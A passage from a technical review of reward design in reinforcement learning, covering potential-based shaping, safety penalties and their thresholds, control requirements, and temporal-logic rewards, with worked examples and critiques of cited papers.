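where S is 1 in a safe state and 0 otherwise, and T and C score progress and comfort between 0 and 1. An unsafe state gets 0 however close it is to the target, and comfort counts for little until the agent is nearly there. On eight robotics benchmarks the researchers' method converged faster than earlier ones, and they also ran the learned policies on small real racing cars without further adaptation. By the theorem, though, a ranking that appears only in the potential can do no more than guide learning. If the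 best policy itself must put safety first, the ranking has to be in the task reward.

### Conditions to check

The potential must be zero wherever a run ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why, using an example with two end states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the program keeps these potentials, entering the first state earns 100 + 10γ and entering the second earns 1,000γ, where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99. The same rule applies when several agents learn together. Potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of strategies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone, but nonzero potentials at the end of a run can create new ones.

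A constant bonus also breaks this rule. In a task that never ends, adding 0.2 to every reward raises the value of every policy equally. But the two-route task ends, and a robot that could stand still at the fork forever would collect 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, compared with 1.19 for taking the short route. Müller and Kudenko (2025) say in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that an earlier analysis of constant bonuses overlooked this.

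Researchers disagree about what potential to use for the state a run is in when it reaches its time limit. Grześ sets it to zero, as for any other state where a run stops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential, which suits a learner that treats the cut-off as an interruption and estimates the rewards still to come. For other learners, this leaves an extra term in the total reward, and the resulting error shrinks as the limit grows. With a discount factor of 0.99 and Khabibullaev and Dandekar's limit of 324 steps, the extra term is at most 4 per cent of the largest potential, but with a limit of 50 steps it could be 60 per cent.

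Potentials may change during training, for instance because a neural network supplies them. The ranking of policies stays the same if each state's potential has the same value when the agent leaves the state as when it entered. Suppose the robot enters a cell whose potential is 0.5, and an update raises this to 0.7 before the robot moves on. If the program uses the new value, then with γ = 0.9 the robot gains 0.45 on entering and loses 0.63 on leaving, after discounting, and the difference stays in its return. The correct term is γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached s and s′.

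Many algorithms also store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If the stored rewards include shaping from several versions of the potential, the shaping terms do not cancel. Storing the task reward separately and recomputing the shaping for every stored step after each update to the potential fixes this. Bahrpeyma says reward normalisation may also break guarantees in practice. Dividing every reward by one fixed number is harmless, but common implementations keep adjusting the number during training.

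### Hints that are not functions of the state

A designer may want to give hints about actions as well as states, so that the potential becomes Φ(s, a). The telescoping sum then leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recount the attempts to deal with this. A 2003 solution adds the potential back to the learned values whenever the agent chooses an action. A 2015 method was supposed to turn any reward into a safe potential of this kind, but a group that included one of its inventors later proved that it protects only the first action of a run. The group instead proposed fading the extra reward to zero during training, which is safe but gives up the hint.

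Forbes and colleagues studied intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for novelty or surprise. These bonuses depend on everything the agent has seen so far. They can also distract it. An agent rewarded for failing to predict what comes next may end up watching a screen of random images. For tasks in which every run ends, the researchers extended the theorem to potentials that depend on any variables, including the whole history of training. Their method PBIM (potential-based intrinsic motivation) converts a novelty bonus into a potential-based form. GRM (generalized reward matching) is a wider family of conversions, and they prove that it contains every potential-based shaping function. In two small grid worlds, both methods kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy, and in some cases they sped up training.

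The total extra reward in a run must not depend on the agent's actions, so later deductions have to cancel each bonus. Because of discounting, a longer delay requires a larger deduction. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus 300 steps later takes a deduction about 20 times its size. The proof also assumes that a bonus does not depend on what the agent will do later. This rules out most "empowerment" bonuses, which reward an agent for how much its future actions could affect the world.

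A later method from the same group, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), drops the requirement that the total extra return be the same for every policy. It may depend on the agent's actions, as the bonus of 0.08 for the safe route does, as long as it never makes a worse action score higher than the best one. Enforcing this requires estimates of how good the actions really are, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

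### Shaping as a choice of starting values

None of this shows how much a hint helps. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a simple way to think about that. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a step with reward r, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, ·), the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state.

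One learner receives shaping rewards. Another receives none, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. When both take the same step, the first learner's correction contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because of the shaping reward. The second learner's correction contains the same terms, because Φ(s′) is part of its estimate for the next state and Φ(s) is part of the estimate it is correcting. The corrections are therefore equal at every step, and the two tables always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so the two learners behave identically under nearly all rules for choosing actions, since these compare the Q-values within a state.

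A fixed potential is thus a first guess at the values, which experience then corrects. If the values are stored in a table, the designer can enter the guess directly and skip the shaping rewards. A bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that if the starting values are too low, the time taken to first reach a goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while in deterministic environments high starting values keep it polynomial.

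*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that, in tasks without discounting, a potential can at most double or halve one measure of difficulty. This measure is the expected reward an agent forgoes in travelling from one state to another, taken for the pair of states where this loss is largest. The limit holds because the total reward for a round trip is the same with or without shaping, so if a potential reduces the loss in one direction, it increases the loss by the same amount in the other.

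In their 2025 paper, Müller and Kudenko looked at the first updates of Q-learning. If all estimates start at the same value Q₀, trying an action raises its estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. An action whose estimate rises looks better than the untried ones, so the agent repeats it. The researchers tested this on a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal values as the potential, so that optimal moves earned 0 and all others less. Starting values of 1 and −1 both kept the agent from converging within 100,000 steps. In the first case it had to try everything, and in the second it stuck with the first poor moves it happened to make. A starting value of 0 worked but took long to settle, and one very close to 0 worked best. (The paper gives this value as 0.01, though its reasoning calls for a number just below zero.)

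The starting values of a neural network are awkward to set, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. They add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the end states, which adds b to the reward for every move that does not end the run. The right b makes up for any mismatch between the rewards and the starting values. But the reward for the final move changes by b/(1 − γ), which is 100b when the discount factor γ is 0.99. All endings may therefore look attractive to the agent, or all may look bad, whether or not it has reached the goal.

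If the potential is too large, an agent may at first learn to avoid the goal. On the safe route above, the potential rose to 1.5 and the step into the goal earned −0.5. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and the estimates start at 0, the potential should stay between 0 and 1. A smooth potential can also penalise progress. Suppose it rises from 0 to 1 over 1,000 small steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. Each step adds 0.001, but discounting subtracts 1% of the potential already reached, so every step forward earns a negative reward once the potential passes about 0.1.

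### Lava and loops

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested such effects in 160 training runs, with ten runs for each condition. They used PPO, a popular algorithm that changes a neural-network policy in small steps, and fixed the comparisons and most of the statistical tests in advance. The agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the single opening in a line of wall or lava. It saw only a 7-by-7 or a 5-by-5 area, and stepping into lava ended the attempt. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest open path. A third extra reward was given for getting closer in a straight line, with no penalty for moving away.

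The table gives the results for lava. Success is the average success rate (from 0 to 1) over all of training, and early deaths are the share of runs that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| Extra reward | Success, 7-by-7 view | Success, 5-by-5 view | Early deaths, 7-by-7 view | Early deaths, 5-by-5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 23% | 19% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53% | 58% |
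| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 29% | 43% |
| Bonus without a charge | 0.00 | not tested | 8% | not tested |

Without shaping, the agent mostly failed because it could not find the opening, and 88 per cent of the runs that ran out of time ended on the near side of the lava. The shortest-path potential leads through the opening, while the straight-line potential often points at the lava. The bonus without a penalty failed in all 20 runs across the two tasks, with the agent going round in loops. These results fit the theory well. Both potentials had the same optimal policies, but only the shortest-path potential helped the agent.

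The early deaths follow from the rule that end states must have a potential of 0. The potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but it also had to be 0 at lava, which ends the run. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned about +0.5, while the best ordinary step under the straight-line potential earned about +0.12. Over a complete run, shaping adds the same discounted total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But an untrained agent has not learned this yet, so a designer training on a real machine should not expect shaping to make early training safer.

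On the easier task with walls and the smaller view, every agent trained without shaping learned, but three of the ten trained with the shortest-path potential never did and went round in loops until time ran out. With a negative potential, an agent receives a small reward at every step for standing still, and in the failed runs the undiscounted reward was higher for running out of time than for reaching the goal. After the researchers shifted the potential so that standing still gave a negative reward, two of ten agents still never learned. The small positive rewards therefore cannot be the whole cause, and the rest remains unexplained.

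### Hints written by language models

Designers increasingly ask a language model to write the extra reward. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for nine grid tasks and four simulated robots, without requiring the potential form. For a task in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, one generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that keeps walking can collect up to 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, which is more than it gets for reaching the goal. The trained agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5 per cent of the time.

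Such rewards still often help. Success on this task averaged 2 per cent without shaping and 58 per cent with a reward written in one attempt. It rose to 98 per cent when the language model was warned about typical mistakes and could revise its function after short trial runs. On a small lava task, however, the agent succeeded 64 per cent of the time without shaping, 38 per cent with the first attempt and 54 per cent after revision. Revision may also contribute less than these figures suggest. When Wang and colleagues added the same general advice to the one-shot prompt and tested three language models on two tasks, none of the six differences between one-shot and revised rewards was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

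A language model can also supply the potential. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses one to divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current subgoal from 0 to 1. The paper offers a proof that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged however wrong the scores are. But its algorithm uses the current subgoal's score at both ends of a step, so once a subgoal is complete, the next step subtracts the new subgoal's score instead of the old one's. If the old score was 1 and the new one is 0, the agent keeps a bonus of γ for each completed subgoal, and the sum of shaping rewards does not telescope. Using the new subgoal's score for the state the agent arrives in would fix this.

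Their numerical check has only three states and no change of subgoal, so it could not reveal the problem. It does show an error in how the end state is handled. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best value fell from 0.9 to 0.71, but the theorem gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 if the end state has a potential of zero. The optimal policy still stayed the same in this small example. The researchers switched shaping off in the training runs because calling the language model twice at every step would have taken weeks.

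Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained agents with a potential of this kind in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. A small vision-language model compares two images of a simulated robot arm and labels which is closer to a goal described in words. A neural network learns a score from these labels, and the potential is that score mapped to between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1. After each update, the program recomputes the shaping for all stored steps.

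The judgements were often wrong, with between 48 and 75 per cent correct on seven tasks, compared with 49.5 per cent for always choosing the same image. On each of the four tasks judged by one of the two models, at least 80 per cent of the answers favoured whichever image came second. Agents still learned faster on every task than with the task reward alone, though only slightly faster where the judgements were no better than chance. On a button-pressing task where 59 per cent of the judgements were correct, they also learned faster than with a detailed reward written by people. An earlier method, which adds the learned score directly to the reward, interfered with learning on three of the tasks.

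To isolate the effect of wrong judgements, the researchers replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave correct answers at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents at each rate to open a door. Agents learned faster as the rate rose, and better-than-chance answers began to produce gains at 60 per cent. Below 50 per cent, agents tended to perform worse at first than those trained without shaping. But they still learned to open the door when every answer was wrong, so that the potential led away from the goal.

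## Choosing rewards and penalties so that the best policy meets the requirement

To get the two-route robot to take the safe route, the designer has to change its task reward. The simplest change is to add a penalty for falling, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. The robot stays on the short route if the penalty is too small, while too large a penalty can slow learning and, where some risk is unavoidable, stop the robot from setting out at all.

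### How large a penalty the robot needs

Suppose a fall costs p. On the second move of the short route, the robot earns 1 nine times in ten and loses p otherwise, so the route is worth

0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1p) = 0.81 − 0.09p.

The robot never falls on the safe route, which is still worth 0.729. The safe route is therefore optimal once p exceeds 0.081/0.09 = 0.9.

If the floor is less slippery and the risk of falling is only 0.02, the short route is worth 0.9 × (0.98 − 0.02p), and the threshold rises to 8.5. For any risk q below 0.19, the threshold is 0.19/q − 1. The penalty for each fall has to be larger when the risk is lower because the robot incurs it less often. At a risk of one in 1,000 the threshold is 189, and no single penalty is large enough for every possible risk.

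The right penalty thus depends on the dynamics, which the designer may not know exactly, but bounds are enough. If the risk is between 0.05 and 0.15, the lower end gives the highest threshold, 2.8, and any penalty above that works for the whole range. Exceeding the threshold by a good margin also helps. With a penalty of 1, the short route is worth only about 1 per cent less than the safe one, at 0.72, so an agent with a nearly optimal policy may still take it.

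### Why a finite penalty is enough without randomness

In a deterministic system, an action either leads to failure or does not, so a low probability of failure cannot reduce the expected penalty. Discounting can still reduce it if the failure comes long after the mistake. For this reason, Massiani and colleagues need a bound on the time to failure to show that some finite penalty makes every optimal controller safe.

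Let T be the largest number of steps a doomed system can last, and R the largest reward per step it can collect on the way. A doomed state is then worth at most

R(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ) − γᵀp.

Every state in the viability kernel has at least some fixed value, because the agent can stay safe from there and never incur the penalty. Raising the penalty p lowers the value of the doomed states without limit but does not change that lower bound. When p is large enough, the gap in value between any viable state and any doomed state exceeds any extra reward for the step that leaves the kernel, so no optimal controller leaves it.

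A safe controller never incurs the penalty, so the penalty does not change how safe controllers rank. If the penalty is large enough that the best controller under the penalised reward is safe, that controller is also the best safe controller under the original reward. The same holds for any larger penalty. In practice, very large penalties can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems, so Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. Some algorithms adjust the penalty during training for this reason.

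### What raises the threshold

The penalty is discounted by a factor of γᵀ, so the threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure, T. Massiani and colleagues calculate the threshold for a robot on a shelf, using a reward deliberately designed to favour falling. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the near end. Suppose rewards shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time, and the robot takes five units to cross the shelf. Their formula gives a threshold of 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, 39 if it lasts three and 295 if it lasts five.

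Slower discounting lowers the threshold only up to a point. For the fall of one unit, the threshold drops from 6.9 to 4.4 when the time in which rewards shrink by a factor of e increases from half a unit to one unit. At ten units, the threshold is back up to 5.4, because the penalty for crossing the shelf counts for more, which makes jumping off better by comparison.

A designer can also shorten the delay by penalising an earlier event. In the braking example, a penalty given when the car can no longer stop in time can be smaller than one given at impact.

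The size of the penalty needed also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues computed exact values on a grid for a simplified satellite, which fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. The discount factor was 0.6, so penalties counted for much less the later they came. With a reward of 1 for resting at the target height and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. Giving the reward whenever the satellite was near the target height, whatever its speed, required a penalty of 111, since a satellite on its way to failure could collect rewards as it flew past the target. Another task reward deducted points for high speed and thruster use. It required a penalty of 136, since a long, safe manoeuvre could lose more points than a quick crash that ended the deductions.

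Rewards available only in viable states do not raise the threshold, and neither do negative rewards given only in doomed states. Without a task reward, viable states have a value of 0 and doomed states have a negative value under any positive penalty. Solving that problem therefore shows the designer which states are in the viability kernel.

### When failure is a matter of chance

Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to systems with random disturbances if the agent can stay within a set of states that is safe under any disturbance. If no such set exists, they expect penalties to do harm.

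In the robot example, larger penalties can become harmful. Suppose the last move of the safe route now has a 0.01 risk of a fall, and the robot may also stand still at the fork for a reward of 0. The safe route is worth 0.729 × (0.99 − 0.01p), which is negative once p exceeds 99. The robot takes the short route for penalties below about 1.07 and the safe route for penalties between 1.07 and 99. Above 99 it never leaves the fork. This satisfies the requirement "never fall", but a designer who wanted the robot to reach the goal has specified the wrong requirement.

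A penalty also cannot reliably enforce a chosen level of risk. Suppose the designer accepts one fall in 20 runs on the original two routes, so that the best permitted policy takes the short route half the time. A penalty below 0.9 makes the robot always take the short route, which is too risky, and a penalty above 0.9 makes it always take the safe route, which is more cautious than necessary. At exactly 0.9, every mixture of the two routes is optimal, so the learner may settle on any of them. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a two-state example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. A limit on expected cost suits such tasks better.

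### A bound that needs only a short horizon

Massiani and colleagues' threshold depends on the value of the worst viable state, which a designer rarely knows. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma instead use a cruder bound that needs only the discount factor, the smallest and largest rewards per step (r_min and r_max), and a number H such that failure occurs within H steps of becoming unavoidable.

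In their version of the problem, a failed agent stays in the failure state for ever and pays C at every step. An agent that takes an unsafe action collects at most r_max for H steps and then pays C for ever, so its return is at most

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).

An agent that takes a safe action can stay safe from then on. In the worst case it collects r_min at every step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the second number exceeds the first, and rearranging gives

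C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C must exceed 0.106 for H = 10, 1.73 for H = 100, and about 23,000 for H = 1,000. The bound is therefore practical when failure follows soon after the mistake, as it does for a car with good brakes.

These penalties apply at every step, forever. Many programs instead end the run at a failure, so the designer has to apply the whole sum C/(1 − γ) at once, which is 10.6 for H = 10 and 173 for H = 100. For H = 10, a doomed agent that collects 1 per step for ten steps gains 9.56 after discounting, and a penalty of 10.57 at the end of those steps also discounts to 9.56. Applying the per-step penalty of 0.106 only once would leave almost all of that gain in place.

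Shifting the rewards also changes the penalty required. If the rewards lie between −1 and 0, the one-off penalty for H = 10 must exceed 110.6. An agent that can lose 1 at every step forever has a strong reason to end the run early, and the penalty must outweigh that too.

The bound makes the optimal policy safe, but finding that policy requires knowing the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues therefore extend the result to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states. They compute values by assuming that the worst state in the set always comes next. If the set always contains the true next state, and some action in the current state has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), then the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. Where the agent has little data, the set has to be large and the worst-case values are low, so the theorem may not guarantee safety there.

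SMBPO, the program they tested, trains several neural networks to predict the next state, simulates ten-step runs from states the agent has visited, and uses the formula to set C from the rewards seen so far. The theorem does not cover SMBPO, because the program averages over the networks' predictions. It does not take the worst case because that was too cautious and harmed exploration.

The researchers tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The cheetah failed if its head touched the ground, and the others failed if they fell over. The researchers removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it would have partly revealed the safety requirement. Over five training runs per method, SMBPO matched or beat four earlier safe-learning methods on return, with far fewer failures. With C set to 0, it learned about as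 fast but failed more often. When the researchers fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer failures but slower progress on the task. All the robots still failed at times during training, which the bound does not rule out.

An appendix sketches a version for random dynamics. It calls an action acceptable if the agent can then keep the probability of ever failing below p, and assumes that after any unacceptable action the agent fails within H steps with probability at least q. The formula for C works only if qγᴴ is larger than p, but the appendix notes that q cannot exceed p, so this condition never holds. The two-route robot had the same problem with small risks. If one action has a risk just below p and another has a risk just above it, the penalty reduces both values by nearly the same amount, and a modest difference in reward can determine which action the agent chooses.

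### Estimating the penalty during training

If the designer cannot work out the threshold, the program can try to estimate it while the agent learns. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL* (reward-only safe reinforcement learning), consider the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policies as safe as possible whatever the task rewards are. In a random environment, "as safe as possible" means having the lowest achievable probability of failure, which may be above zero.

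Nangue Tasse and colleagues bound this penalty using the environment's diameter, which measures how long runs can last, and its controllability, which measures how much the agent's choices change the probability of failure. A safer policy gives up at most the range of rewards times the length of a run, and saves the penalty times the reduction in risk. For the two-route robot, with rewards between 0 and 1, four moves and a difference in risk of 0.1, this gives a penalty of 1 × 4/0.1 = 40, which is safe but far above the 0.9 the robot needs. A much better general method is unlikely, since the researchers also prove that estimating the smallest penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

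Their practical algorithm therefore relies on the values the agent has learned so far. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes its simplest form. The program tracks the lowest and highest state values the agent has estimated and uses the difference between them as the penalty for unsafe transitions. It adds no settings to tune and works with any underlying learning algorithm.

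For the two-route robot, exact values would give a penalty of at most 1 if the estimates start at 0. This is just enough when the risk of falling is 0.1, but far too little when it is 0.02. Learned estimates vary more than exact values, and an unlucky fall can push an estimate below zero, which raises the penalty. This may well help in practice, but it is not a guarantee.

In experiments on a grid with lava, the agent learned a small penalty and took the short route when its moves always succeeded. When moves often went astray, it learned a larger penalty and took a longer route away from the lava. The researchers also tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where a collision ended the run. Robots trained with two standard methods for constrained problems, with constraint thresholds set to zero, still collided fairly often. The learned penalty cut failures sharply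 but reduced task reward somewhat. A threshold of zero is the case in which the theory favours penalties. Massiani and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark in which plain penalties did better than one of the same two methods.

### Arriving on time and staying there

Control engineers often need a system to meet specific performance targets as well as avoid failure. A pendulum should be upright within a certain time (the settling time) and then stay close to upright, with the remaining distance called the steady-state error. Ordinary rewards do not translate easily into a particular settling time or steady-state error. For example, *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) cites earlier findings that rewards based on the squared error can leave a noticeable steady-state error.

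Squaring the error makes the penalty for small errors very small. An error of 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.01 per step, and the control effort needed to remove it may be penalised more than that. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* adds a separate reward aimed at the remaining error. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) sums two bell-shaped rewards for a small drone, with separate coefficients for a fast early response and for final accuracy. The designers tune the coefficients by intuition and warn that too large a penalty on abrupt actions can bring the steady-state error back. Neither paper's reward guarantees a particular settling time.

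*Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues, 2023) gives a procedure for choosing rewards and penalties so that the best policy meets the requirement in deterministic systems. The designer chooses a goal region around the target with a radius equal to the permitted steady-state error, a deadline for entering the region, and a time until which the system must not leave it. The procedure adds a bonus for every step that ends inside the region and a penalty for leaving it. It also produces a threshold, σ, and any run with a return above σ meets the requirement.

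For example, suppose the agent must reach the region by step 4 and stay there through step 10. The bonus is 1 per step inside the region, there is no other reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. A run that arrives at step k and stays forever has a discounted return of 10 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, which is 7.29 for step 4 and 6.561 for step 5. If σ is 6.561, no run that arrives after step 4 can exceed it.

The penalty for leaving must keep runs that arrive on time but leave too soon from being worth more than 6.561. The most rewarding of these runs is inside from the first step, leaves at step 10 and returns at step 11. Without a penalty it would be worth 9.61, so the penalty must take off at least 3.05 after discounting. A reward at step 10 is multiplied by 0.9⁹ = 0.387, so the penalty has to be at least 7.88. With that penalty, every run worth more than 6.561 arrives by step 4 and stays through step 10.

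The formulas of De Lellis and colleagues do the same on top of any existing bounded reward. The bonus must be large enough that the worst step inside the region earns at least as much as the best step outside.

If any policy has a return above σ, the optimal policy does too, and therefore meets the requirement. But the dynamics may not allow such a policy, and the designer cannot use the procedure to find out in advance whether they do. The procedure includes only a quick test that catches some impossible cases. For example, a system that moves at most 1 metre per step cannot reach a goal 50 metres away within 40 steps.

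The threshold also applies to policies that are not optimal, so a designer can run any policy from the starting state and compare its return with σ. A policy with a return below σ may still meet the requirement. In the small case, a run that arrives at step 4 and leaves for a single step at step 11 meets the requirement but has a return of only about 4.2.

In a simulator, the designer could watch whether the system arrives on time and stays. The threshold is more useful when the agent has learned estimates of its returns, because the designer can then compare the estimate for any state with σ without running the policy from that state. The comparison is correct if the estimate and the true return are on the same side of σ, which is guaranteed when the estimate's error is smaller than the distance from the true return to σ.

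De Lellis and colleagues tested the procedure on two standard simulations with a discount factor of 0.99. In both, the system had to reach the goal within 500 steps and stay there until step 1,000. In the first simulation, a pendulum started hanging down and had to swing up and balance. With σ set to 10,000, the bonus was about 15,200 per step and the penalty for leaving was about 35 billion. Q-learning found a policy that met the requirement in all five training sessions.

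The returns during training nevertheless got worse as the agent learned. It took a random action in one step out of 20, and the more time it spent balancing, the more often such an action knocked the pendulum out of the goal region and incurred the enormous penalty. Because training returns are a poor guide here, the researchers suggest pausing training at intervals, running the policy without random actions, and ending training once its return exceeds σ.

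The second simulation was a lunar lander that had to come to rest on a pad. Here σ was 12,000, the bonus about 3,040 and the penalty about 6.9 billion. The agent used a neural network, and all five sessions again produced policies that met the requirement. This time the average training return rose above σ, because the simulator ended each training run after a successful landing, before the agent could leave the pad.

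Discounting makes the penalties this large. In the pendulum task, a reward at step 1,000 counts for less than one twenty-thousandth of a reward at the first step, so the penalty for leaving must be about 2.3 million times the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.999 and no other reward, the same formulas give a ratio of about 1,070. De Lellis and colleagues acknowledge that large but infrequent rewards can make learning harder, especially for neural networks, and recommend the smallest bonus and penalty that satisfy the conditions.

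## Rewarding sequences of events described in temporal logic

The procedure for the pendulum handles one pattern of events, arriving by a deadline and then staying. Other tasks need different patterns. For example, a cleaning robot may have to stay out of the stairwell and keep returning to its charger for as long as it runs. The designer can write such a requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL) and have a program derive the reward from it.

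### From a formula to a reward

The requirement "visit the charger infinitely often and never enter the stairwell" looks like this in LTL:

G F charger ∧ G ¬stairwell.

G means "always", F means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". "Infinitely often" becomes "always eventually", because at every step there must be another visit later. The designer also gives the program a labelling that marks which states have the robot at the charger and which have it in the stairwell.

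The program first translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels one step at a time. This formula needs only two automaton states, "intact" and "broken". The automaton starts in "intact" and stays there until the robot enters the stairwell. It then moves to "broken" and never leaves. Each time the robot is at the charger while the automaton is intact, the automaton makes what is called an accepting transition. A run satisfies the formula exactly when it contains infinitely many accepting transitions. (An automaton with this rule is a Büchi automaton.)

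The program then combines the automaton with the MDP into a system called the product. Each product state is a pair such as (kitchen, intact), so a building with 20 rooms and an automaton with two states give 40 product states. When the robot moves, the automaton reads the label of the new room and updates its half of the pair. This doesn't require the transition probabilities, because the program only has to run the automaton alongside the robot or its simulator.

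Finally, the program gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and 0 for everything else, and an ordinary learning algorithm finds a policy using these rewards. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) uses this method without first learning a model of the environment. Its program builds the product as the robot explores, so it doesn't have to list all the pairs in advance.

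Some formulas, such as "eventually stay at the charger forever", need a more complicated automaton than a deterministic Büchi automaton, which would have to distinguish the final stay from a long one that later ends. Hasanbeig and colleagues use an automaton with a nondeterministic jump to a part where leaving the charger counts as failure. The agent can choose when to jump by taking an extra action that means "from now on I stay". A deterministic Rabin automaton needs no such jump, but in the worst case its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

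### Reward machines for tasks that end

Many tasks end when the agent completes the last step, so they do not need a rule about infinitely many visits. For these tasks, the designer can use a reward machine, writing the automaton directly and attaching a reward to each transition.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses a grid task in which the agent must pick up a key and then open a door. Its reward machine has three states: no key, key in hand, and door open. The agent observes both its surroundings and the machine's state.

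They used PPO to train agents with and without the machine on grids of seven sizes, with five training runs for each combination. On the largest grid, 12 by 12, agents with the machine needed 27 steps on average and agents without it needed 926. The average reward was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without it, and the spread of the lower figure is consistent with one success in five runs. Chance played a large part, since agents without the machine did as well as the others on the 7-by-7 grid but apparently succeeded only once in five runs on the smaller 6-by-6 grid. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the machine's rewards from the effect of letting the agent observe the machine's state.

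A correct machine does not ensure that the agent learns the whole task. In a second experiment, a cart had to balance a pole while it moved to region A on its left and then to region B on its right. The reward was 1 per step at first, 2 after the cart had reached A, and 10 whenever it was in B. Successful agents collected about 3,000 per run, but some agents stayed on the left and collected about 800. The researchers then added a second machine, which ended the run if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps. With it, all ten training runs produced agents that completed the task.

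### Why no single discount factor works

The recipe has a flaw that is easier to see with a simpler formula. Suppose the robot only has to reach the charger once. Action A is certain to get it there, but after a delay of six steps. Action B gets it there immediately with probability 0.95, and otherwise the robot breaks down. Under the formula "eventually charger", A is the better action because it satisfies the formula with probability 1.

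With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, A is worth 0.99⁶ = 0.941 and B is worth 0.95, so the optimal policy chooses B. Raising the discount factor to 0.992 makes A worth more, but B is worth more again if the delay in reaching A is seven steps. At 0.999, a delay of 52 steps has the same effect. For any discount factor below 1, a long enough delay makes the optimal policy choose B.

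In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot choose a reward and discount factor that work for every set of probabilities. This holds even if the reward can depend on the entire history of the run.

Their proof uses a system in which the agent can take a direct route to the goal or enter a waiting state. If the direct route always works and the agent can never leave the waiting state, any correct reward must make the direct route better by some margin. Now suppose the waiting agent has a tiny chance of moving on to the goal at each step. It reaches the goal with probability 1, but so late that discounting makes the difference negligible, and the direct route keeps nearly all of its margin. If the direct route also fails very occasionally, it still earns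 more reward, even though waiting is now the only choice that reaches the goal with probability 1.

Alur and colleagues also consider methods that change both the environment and the reward, provided that a program can still simulate the new environment without knowing the transition probabilities. One such method takes the product of the environment with an automaton. Another adds a final "success" state, which the run enters with a small probability after each accepting transition. The agent tries to maximise its chance of reaching that state.

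This method works if the probability of ending the run is small enough, but how small depends on the system. Suppose the robot can use either of two chargers. The loop around the far charger carries no risk, but the robot has a 5 per cent risk of falling into the stairwell on the way there. The loop around the near charger passes the stairs, and the robot falls on one lap in 10,000. In an endless run it is certain to fall eventually, so using the near charger satisfies the original formula with probability 0, while using the far one satisfies it with probability 0.95.

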